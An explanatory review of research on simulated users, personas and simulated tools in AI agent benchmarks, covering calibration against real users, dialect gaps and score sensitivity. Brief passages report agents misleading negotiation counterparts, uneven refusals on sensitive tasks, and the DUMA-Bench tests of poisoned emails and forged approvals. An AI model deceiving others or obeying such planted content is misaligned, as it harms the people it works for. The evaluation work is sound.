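Developers normally train a language model to write the assistant's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained one to write the user's side, using 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o first summarized what each user wanted, leaving out the details. The model, UserLM-8b, then learned to predict each of the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the user had stopped. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 without assistant training, which worked better than starting from one with it.

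UserLM-8b behaved much more like people than GPT-4o did in several ways. Its opening messages were about as varied as people's, and it was far better at recognizing when to end a conversation. It also stayed in its role more reliably. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant doesn't know the answer and asks the user for it. UserLM-8b avoided answering its own question 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

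Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring mathematics and programming problems to an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't test the assistant with real people on the same problems. UserLM-8b gave the assistant less of the necessary information than GPT-4o did. It also often added demands that weren't in the task, such as avoiding certain built-in functions in a program. Real users do both, but some of the drop may come from harder or incomplete tasks.

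UserLM-8b did poorly on customer-service tasks, with an index of 62.0 in the study by Zhou and colleagues, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. It averaged 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame its limited ability to follow complex instructions. This is plausible because the model is small and learned from vague summaries, whereas a τ-bench script is full of exact conditions. Naous and colleagues themselves needed extra rules to filter its output in the mathematics and programming test, and they note that it imitates a general audience rather than any particular group of users.

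### Borrowing the habits of real users

RealUserSim instructs a general-purpose language model to imitate a real person's writing habits. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 7,275 profiles, each based on one user's WildChat conversations. A profile contains up to 15 commands, usually with examples from the person's own messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and the examples show how often and where. In a test, the simulated user takes the content of its messages from the task's script and their style from the profile.

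Zhu and colleagues recreated 600 real conversations using simulated users, with and without profiles, and had GPT-4o judge whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. Profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge already matched 93% of the time without a profile and didn't improve. The average for the other four (personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing) rose from about 7% to 33%, so even with profiles, simulated users failed to match real ones in these respects about two thirds of the time. Writing style remained the hardest to imitate, at 26.2%, because GPT-4o struggles to write messily even when told to.

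On τ-bench, adding profiles lowered the agent's average success rate slightly, by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. When the researchers randomly reassigned the profiles among the tasks, results for the same language model typically varied by more than that, 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks. The agent did better with profiles in three of the twelve combinations of language model and domain. Profiles may lower the average success rate, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

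Individual failures are more informative than the averages. A terse customer told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and it canceled four instead of two. Another customer, who wanted compensation, demanded a refund in capitals, and the agent took it as a request to cancel. A careful agent could avoid both mistakes by asking a question. In a third case, the simulated user was scripted to insist on a refund five times and then give up without canceling, but it followed a hesitant person's profile and agreed to cancel at the first attempt. The agent failed that task because the simulated user broke its script. Somebody has to read the conversations to avoid blaming the agent for the simulation's faults.

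The profiles also come from people chatting with a general chatbot, who tend to be young and educated, and two thirds of them contributed only one conversation. To get more out of such records, a newer system described in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) learns a numerical representation of how people behave and can generate new users from it, whereas RealUserSim can only reuse the people it has on file. The old faults are still common enough that the AI judge in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has instructions to penalize simulated users for polishing a terse person's messages or merging several follow-up questions into one. A shop could build profiles from its own chat records, so that its simulated customers would at least write like people who have asked that shop for a refund.

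## Which people do simulated users represent badly?

A shop that builds customer profiles from its chat records will have few for people who avoid chat or quit after two messages. A simulated user with no profile has a similar gap, because a language model given no instructions about dialect, age or country writes in its default style. To see whom that style fits, Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer, and compared an agent's results with each group to its results with a simulated user.

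### One agent, 18 tasks and nine groups

The agent ran on GPT-4o, released in May 2024. To choose tasks, Seshadri and colleagues first ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successful runs, from zero to five, and picked three from each level. A version of Yusuf Rossi's keyboard and thermostat exchange succeeded in four of the five runs. The researchers also removed names and personality traits from the scripts, so Yusuf became "User b63" and was no longer described as detail-oriented.

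Each participant did four of the 18 tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier half. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people, and the other had 22. In the United States, the researchers recruited White participants who mostly use Standard American English (SAE) and Black participants who mostly use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. They split each of these into three age groups and left out people who said they mix the two dialects. The participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all between 18 and 34.

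### The calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues measure how well the simulated user predicts results with people by comparing success rates at each level of difficulty. Let hᵢ be the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ its success rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ the share of the human conversations that were at that level. Then:

Calibration error = 100 × Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

The calibration error is the average size of the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users at each level of task difficulty, with more weight given to levels with more human conversations. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans, a gap of 21.0 points. Over all six levels, the calibration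 error for Americans was 15.1.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an ordinary average, but not in the calibration error. The agent's average with the simulated user was 50% by design, because the six levels are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. Its average with SAE speakers was 50.6%. Judged by these averages alone, the simulated user would seem an almost perfect stand-in for these customers, but the calibration error was 11.7.

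Some of that error is noise. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. With 40 people doing four tasks each, there are only about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulated user would have a calibration error of several points. Large differences between groups are therefore more informative than the error for any one group.

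### Dialect, age and country

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over (22 people) | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
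| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, and the simulated user also predicted its performance with them less accurately. The gap in success rates remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). It grew with age, from 8 percentage points among the youngest participants to 12 in the middle group and 19 among the oldest. The oldest group included only 22 AAVE speakers, so the size of its gap is uncertain, but the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

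The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, though a difference of five points could easily go undetected in samples this small. The two columns need separate attention because the agent succeeded almost as often with Indian participants as with young SAE speakers, yet the simulated user represented Indian participants as poorly as it did young AAVE speakers.

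The study doesn't explain the dialect gap. SAE and AAVE speakers used about the same number of words per message and were about equally polite. However, the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers. Race and dialect always went together in the recruitment, so other differences between the two groups could also have contributed.

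Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on how the agent carries out requests, and might overlook customers who misunderstand a question or leave out part of what they want.

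### The same agent with different customers

If s is the share of users who speak AAVE and everyone else speaks SAE, the agent's overall success rate in percent is:

50.6 × (1 − s) + 39.4 × s = 50.6 − 11.2s

The same agent's headline figure is 49.5% if one user in ten speaks AAVE and 45.0% if half do. Testing with the simulated user gives 50% in both cases because its script doesn't mention dialect. That estimate is half a point too high for the first population and five points too high for the second.

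Failures that affect only a small group also barely change the overall success rate. If 2% of customers spoke a dialect that the agent couldn't handle at all, and the rest spoke SAE, the rate would fall only from 50.6% to 49.6%. A tester would need to measure that group's success rate separately to notice the problem.

Changing the language model behind the simulated user changed the agent's success rate almost as much as changing the dialect did. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. It was 67.8% with GPT-4o and 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking. The newer models may have seen the tasks in training, which could explain some of the difference.

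Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the agent partly because it came out before τ-bench and so couldn't have memorized the tasks, but GPT-4o is now far behind the models that a shop would use. A newer agent would probably succeed more often with everyone. The dialect gap might shrink if better language understanding removes the mistakes over details, or it might persist if the remaining failures come from what users leave out. Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent, but only American participants. Both studies were in English, and Seshadri and colleagues tested only retail tasks, so they provide little evidence about customers who write in Swahili or need help with a bank loan.

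### Patients who leave out symptoms

In medicine, simulated users can misrepresent most of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

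When the AI models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

Much of the information was lost in conversation. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 participants left out important details in their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also ignored good suggestions. The AI models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers.

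Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o the same descriptions and told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, which made the AI models look much more useful than they were to people.

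Simulated patients also barely predicted which cases people would find hard. If a case was 30 points easier than another for simulated patients using GPT-4o, it was only about 10 points easier for people choosing an action. There was no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates come from ten cases per AI model and are imprecise, but even their upper limits are far below the one-to-one relationship a good stand-in would have.

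The simulated patients also varied little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and AI model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. The human sample, by contrast, reflected the makeup of the British adult population.

The study has limits similar to the retail study's. The AI models date from 2024, nobody was actually ill, and the researchers tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patient. A simulated patient that held back some symptoms might behave more like a person, but to write one, a tester would need data from people on which symptoms they tend to omit.

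### The same advice for different people

A test can also misrepresent users when it judges the answers. The question "What's the quickest way to pay off my credit card?" might come from someone with a steady job or someone already skipping meals. Advice to spend less on food could be harmless for the first person but dangerous for the second. In the notation used earlier, x has to include the user's circumstances because they affect whether f(x) counts the answer as a failure.

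Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much safety ratings of AI advice change when the rater knows the user's circumstances. They collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once using a client's profile.

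On average, o3 rated the answers about 5 ("safe") without a client profile, but rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable client. For clients with low vulnerability, the average stayed at about 5 or rose slightly, so adding a profile did not by itself lower the ratings.

Vulnerable users may only partly solve the problem by mentioning their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which facts they would be most likely to include, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. The two lists overlapped heavily. But adding the top five facts to the question raised the rating for highly vulnerable clients only from about 3 to almost 4, and the ratings with and without a profile still differed by about one point.

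The main weakness is that no doctor or financial adviser checked o3's ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the ratings fell for all three AI models in both fields. A shop could test its refund agent the same way by telling the grader that the customer needs the refund to pay the rent. A three-week delay might then count as a failure rather than an inconvenience.

A newer test found less evidence of differences between patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, to test a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Changing the patient's race, sex or barriers to care had no significant effect, although the results didn't rule out medically important differences. But when family or friends played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases often changed, usually toward less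 urgent care. Cases written by clinicians can show how a system responds to a fact about a patient, but not how well that patient would have described the symptoms.

### Can personas cover people who are hard to recruit?

Seshadri and colleagues found only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English, but testers can have a language model play thousands of them in an afternoon by giving it a persona, a description of the person to play. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI models that explain care instructions to patients leaving the hospital, balances its 320 simulated cases by health literacy. This keeps patients who struggle with medical information in the sample, whereas they might drop out of a study that relies on volunteers.

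Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, make the best case for test populations that cover the whole range of possible users, including rare ones. They argue that a tester can always reweight such a population later to match the real one. This resembles importance sampling and avoids giving rare users a probability of zero. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had an AI system repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas, keeping the versions whose personas gave the most varied answers to questionnaires.

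On a personality test that was new to the program, its personas covered 62.9% of the range of 1,000 real people's answers, compared with 51.5% for personas based on American demographic statistics. In a simulated trial of a food-delivery subscription, the personas pointed out that older customers might need to order by landline. They found 76.9% of the problems on a list of complaints pooled from all the simulated populations in the comparison. No real customers contributed to the list, so the percentage doesn't account for problems that only they would notice.

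Reweighting works only if the simulated members of a group behave like the real ones. If a simulated speaker of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) gets the same results as a speaker of Standard American English (SAE), giving the AAVE persona half the weight still produces an overall figure of 50.6%, when it should be 45.0%.

Several studies suggest that describing a person to an AI model is rarely enough to make it answer as that person would. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four AI models with 3,200 human participants covering 16 identities. For some groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers tended to resemble outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. When asked about immigration while playing a person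 with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to training text, which often mentions a group but rarely identifies its author as a member. The models they tested date from 2023.

Newer AI models still have trouble turning a description into a distinct way of writing. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, had them play eight kinds of customer, including an anxious one and one who dislikes technology. They measured how often two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas. A score of 50% means the personas are indistinguishable. With ordinary descriptions, the nine AI models that wrote text scored between 40% and 57%. Specifying habits, such as how often the customer hedges or asks questions, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 57% to 67% and GPT-5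 mini's from 45% to 64%, but made almost no difference to the Gemini models. Even the better personas could sound artificial, for example by starting sentence after sentence with "um".

A simulated user who states an identity in standard English is also no substitute for one who writes in the group's dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two small open AI models the same tasks on sensitive subjects, with either a statement of the user's identity or an instruction in dialect. The models refused more often when told that the user was Black, but almost never refused when the instruction was in AAVE or Singaporean English. The dialect was a single artificial sentence, so the study is weak evidence of how models would treat real speakers.

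Seshadri and colleagues tried a subtler cue, giving the simulated user a typical name and city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. Telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 for SAE speakers. Chance may explain part of these changes, but a tester without human results for Kenya could not have known that the Kenyan name and city made the simulation worse.

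More data about real people can make simulated users more accurate, but not reliably. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas built from people's answers to most of a survey predicted the remaining answers best, and that their advantage was especially large for small groups. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of simulations built from rich information about them. A simulator can also match people well overall but match a particular group poorly. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a survey simulator scored 0.85 overall on one measure of agreement with people, where 1 is perfect, but 0.40 for conservatives. The subgroups were small, so the exact difference is uncertain.

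Some of the people simulated users represent badly are defined by what they do, such as deciding not to buy, rather than by demographics. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy, so a shop that used it to test a sales agent would learn least about the customers it was losing.

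In medicine, simulations of the groups that are hardest to recruit are hard to check. In *Beyond Prompt* (2026), human and AI raters preferred new simulated patients with cognitive impairment to earlier versions, but a rater's approval is weaker evidence than a match with real patients. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated patients with depression to real ones and found differences that earlier evaluations had largely missed.

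Personas are more useful when someone who knows the group they represent reads the results. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers used simulated participants to find flaws in planned experiments. One thought the simulated Indians came from "a very 1980s archetype", and another found assumptions that were wrong for her field site in Ethiopia. Both could discard the errors and keep the useful criticisms. Many studies give such readers little to check the personas against. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that 43% targeted a general population without distinguishing groups within it, and only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

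A persona can therefore suggest that the refund agent may fail someone who has no email address, and the shop can confirm this by checking whether the agent offers another way to verify a customer. But a persona can't show that the agent works well for older AAVE speakers, or how often it fails them. To find that out, the shop needs to test the agent with some of those customers, which may be less work than it sounds. The retail study involved about 340 people for 40 minutes or less each, which adds up to a little over 200 hours at most.

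## How far do scores move when only the user or the tools change?

A shop that can't recruit real customers can still measure how much its test depends on the simulated ones. It keeps the agent fixed, replaces the simulated user, and runs the test again. The change in the score is the test's sensitivity to its environment model. Sensitivity doesn't show which simulated user is most like a real customer, but if it is high, the agent's score means little unless the shop also knows which simulated user was used in the test.

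### One agent and seven simulated customers

*UserProxyBench* is a large check of this kind. An agent based on GPT-5.5 worked through 375 tasks for a phone company, an airline, a shop and a bank, taken from the current version of Sierra's benchmark. Seven AI models each played the customer once in every task.

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate, average of four domains | Agent's success rate, retail | Conversations in which the user followed all its instructions |
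|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 77.9% | 86.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 76.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 72.8% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 71.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 58.8% | 59.9% |

The agent's average score varied by 15.2 percentage points depending on who played the customer, more than the nine-point spread in the retail study with American, Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian participants. On retail tasks alone, the range was almost 30 points. On banking tasks it was under 5, probably because the agent failed more than half of them whoever played the customer.

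Some of these differences are luck, since each simulated customer played each task only once. With this many tasks, the standard error of each average is at most about 2.5 points, so the highest and lowest averages of seven equally good customers could easily be 5 or 6 points apart. The 15-point range is too large to be luck alone, but much of it comes from GPT-5.4 mini. The other six customers span only 7.6 points, which luck could largely explain, so the study doesn't show that Gemini 3.5 Flash is an easier customer than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

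### Why early disclosure hardly changes the score

The last column of the table comes from a separate check on the simulated users. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, based on the user's private instructions, and then graded every conversation against them. A user that broke any criterion failed the check. Users failed in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

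The user's most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it, which happened 480 times. In one phone-company task, for example, the customer opened the conversation with a name and a phone number. These breaches lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, and in more than half of the comparisons they raised it. The user abandoned the goal or stopped too soon in only 134 cases, but this lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

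The agent's score depends mainly on the final database, which ends up the same whether the agent asked for the phone number or the customer volunteered it. But among successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much.

A refund agent that never asks for an order number could therefore get a good score if the simulated customers volunteer it. The problem may be worse in training, where an agent would receive the full reward for conversations in which it never had to gather information. *UserProxyBench* raises this possibility but didn't train any agents to test it.

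The success rate alone doesn't show whether the simulated customer followed its instructions. In the phone-company tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47.4% of those conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The grading also has weaknesses. Opus 4.8 judged the conversations by criteria it had written itself, and one researcher checked a small sample. In the phone-company tasks, software could also check whether the user had carried out the required steps on the simulated phone. The user had missed a step in 54 of 658 conversations, and Opus 4.8 found nothing wrong in 23 of these, so the true share of breaches may be higher than 24.4%. The grading also measures how closely the user followed instructions rather than how closely it resembled real customers,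 some of whom do open with their name and number.

### Scores, rankings and directions

A shop choosing between two agents needs to know which is better and may not care if both scores are ten points too high, but a shop deciding whether one agent is ready for release needs an accurate score. A researcher studying whether a new refund policy helps customers may need only the direction of the effect. Changing the simulated user can affect the ranking, the score and the direction of the effect to different degrees.

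Scores move least when the same simulated user is made more or less random. In *DUMA-Bench*, Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents resist attacks such as a poisoned email or a forged approval, with GPT-4o mini as the user. They varied the user model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words. Agents met every security requirement in 71.6% of runs at the lowest temperature and 73.0% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance.

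That result is reassuring about randomness but is little evidence of how scores would change with different users, because the same language model played the same people with the same instructions at every temperature. Even so, success on tasks about protecting customer records rose by 15 points between the lowest and highest temperatures. There were only four such tasks, so one or two of them could account for the rise.

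Replacing the language model that plays the user can also have little effect if the test controls the user tightly. In *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), agents watch a short first-person video of a place such as a kitchen or a shop, then use tools to carry out the user's requests. One part of the simulated user drafts a reply, and another rejects drafts that break the instructions. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the user, no agent's success rate moved by more than 3.7 points, and the ranking of the eight agents did not change. These figures are averages over three kinds of user. One kind states the whole task at once and then leaves the agent to work alone, which gives the user's language model less chance to affect the score.

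A looser simulation gave a different result. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, tested assistants that watch what someone does on a phone and offer to take over a task before being asked. The simulated user accepts or rejects each offer. In a check on 50 scenarios, with four runs of each, three AI models took turns as the user. The assistants' success rates were:

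| Assistant | With GPT-5 mini as the user | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user | With Qwen 3 4B as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

Nathani and colleagues conclude that the order of the assistants stays the same when the user changes. That is nearly true of how often users accepted the assistants' offers, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with all three users. In the success rates, only last place stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 8.5 points with GPT-5 mini as the user, ties with Gemini 3 Flash when it plays the user itself, and trails Gemini 3 Flash by 8 points with Qwen 3 4B as the user.

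The scores fell so far with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user because it was much stricter. It accepted 49.5% of the offers from the assistant that also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5 mini accepted 79.8%. Nathani and colleagues use GPT-5 mini as their standard user because it separates the assistants' scores well. That is a sensible reason for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that people accept offers as readily as GPT-5 mini does.

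In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), changing the AI model that played the user changed the size of an effect but not its direction. AI agents haggled over prices and shares on someone's behalf. In some runs the agent could consult a simulated user, and in others it had only a written description of what the user wanted. The researchers repeated two of their seven games with each of three AI models as the user. In a game about dividing $100, being able to consult the user raised the payout by 24.9%, 24.4% and 10.8% with the three models. In a game about selling a bicycle, the gains were 14.8%, 9.6% and 19.8%.

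All six gains are positive, although each is an average over only three agents and several are too uncertain to rule out zero. But the gain with Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user was the smallest in the first game and the largest in the second, so no single correction factor would convert results from one simulated user to another.

### Changing what the user does

Those comparisons replace the language model but keep the user's role. Changing the role can change the conclusion. Pan and colleagues also tried a passive user who answers every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Across all seven games, an active user raised the payout by 13.7% on average, while a passive one lowered it by 0.3%. The agents still misled the other side more often than they did without a user. A tester who tried only the passive user would conclude that users bring their agents no benefit.

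The rankings in *EgoBench* held up with a new language model but changed with the user's behavior. With a cooperative user who reveals the task step by step, Qwen3.6 Plus narrowly came second of the eight agents, with a success rate of 24.8%. With a user who states everything at once, it came sixth, with 8.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with both users and did better with the second (41.6%) than with the first (36.2%). Liu and colleagues think the step-by-step user helps weaker agents by doing some of the planning and pointing out mistakes.

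Aleksandrov and colleagues found the largest reversal when they compared agents working alone with agents talking to a user. Overall, attacks succeeded in 26.9% of runs without a user and 41.1% with one. The rate for GPT-5 rose from 25.7% to 64.7%, which moved it from fourth safest of 14 AI models to twelfth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest in both cases, at 5.0% and 8.6%.

Adding a user also made the task longer and let the environment change during it, so Aleksandrov and colleagues don't attribute the whole increase to the user. With a user, the attacks' success rate rose from 2.2% to 61.5% in tasks about marketing emails but fell slightly, from 61.0% to 57.9%, in tasks where the agent reads a poisoned email. The poisoned email is in the mailbox with or without a user, so it makes sense that a user adds little there.

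### When a language model plays the tools

Some tests simulate the tools as well. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 382 tasks based on jobs, such as triage nurse and customs officer, that have no public software to test agents on. A language model invents the responses to the agent's tool calls, following a description of the workplace.

When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the tools, eight agents completed 67.9% of the tasks on average. They completed 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator and only 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best agent under all three simulators, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from second place to joint fourth when GPT-5.2 simulated the tools. Of the 28 pairs of agents, 24 were in the same order under Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

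Hu and colleagues blame GPT-5.2, the simulator, for inventing details. In one hospital task, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms that weren't in the description, and the agent put the patient in one of them. Hu and colleagues consider the agent's strategy correct, but the instruction specified the vacated room, so the agent made a real mistake. It could not have made that mistake with the other simulator.

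In another task, GPT-5.2 refused a return because the order's 30-day window had passed. The task's author hadn't intended this check, though a real shop's software might well make it. An unfaithful tool simulator can therefore produce false failures and also reveal real ones.

Task selection also caused part of the drop. Hu and colleagues created the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and discarded those that no agent could solve when that model played the tools, but they did not check whether the remaining tasks could be solved when GPT-5.2 played them.

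### Robustness ratios

Tools also fail in ordinary use, and several tests imitate this on purpose. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, summarize the effect as a ratio:

Robustness = min(success rate with the disturbance / success rate without it, 1)

If the refund agent completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% when tools fail, its robustness to faults is 0.75. The researchers calculate separate ratios for faults, reworded requests, and changes of format, such as renamed fields or dates written differently. They tested 15 AI models on airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and other tools.

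Most of the models scored close to 1 for faults and formats, but their scores for rewording varied more. The same pattern appears in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which lists 13 agents on the full set of 50 tasks, including the faulty ones. Their ratios average 0.97 for both faults and formats, and 0.89 for rewording, with a low of 0.77. The agent at the top of the list completed 58.4% of the ordinary tasks and has a rewording ratio of 0.89, so it completed about 52% of the reworded ones.

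It seems odd that an agent would cope with a server error but not a typo. One reason may be that the rewordings change more than style. GPT-4o wrote them, with instructions to keep the meaning and imitate how people type, so they aren't a sample of real messages. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewording mentions France and asks about Paris, which gives away two of the steps. Other rewordings may accidentally make a task harder.

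The cap at 1 also lowers the averages. If a disturbance makes no difference, luck will still raise some agents' scores and lower others'. The cap removes the increases but keeps the decreases, so the average comes out slightly below 1. A ratio of 0.97 may therefore reflect no weakness.

### How often do the simulated tools fail?

Agents also look robust to faults in this study because they rarely meet one. Rabanser and colleagues set the fault rate at 20% of tool calls. But in the code they print, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which a fault reaches the agent is then:

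0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the experiments ran as described, an agent that makes ten calls has about a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault. Without the retries, the chance would be 89%.

Hu and colleagues made faults much more common. By default, each task has two faults, each affecting two calls in a row. A task takes about 16 calls on average, so roughly a quarter of them go wrong. A clear fault returns an error message, such as a timeout, while a silent fault returns a normal-looking answer with something missing, such as only the first two items of a longer list. The agent can recover from either kind by trying again, but only if it notices the fault.

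| Agent | No faults | Clear faults | Silent faults | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Average of nine agents | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% | 54.4% |

Silent faults did more damage than clear ones for all nine agents. The refund agent could have the same problem if the order database returned only two of a customer's five orders. It might tell the customer that the other three don't exist, and nothing in the database's response would suggest checking again. Rabanser and colleagues tested nearly all clear faults. Incomplete or empty responses make up 7% of the faults, or about one call in 700 after the retries, so their high ratios are almost no evidence of how agents handle silent faults.

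Neither study took its fault rates from records of a real system. Rabanser and colleagues describe their faults as common in production but give no data for the 20% or for the mix of types. Hu and colleagues chose two faults of two calls as a default, and this choice affects scores. When the tests used both kinds of fault, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of the tasks with one fault per task and 60.2% with four. Nathani and colleagues also chose their levels, making tools fail with a probability of 10%, 20% or 40%. The assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded between 40% and 45% of the time at all three levels.

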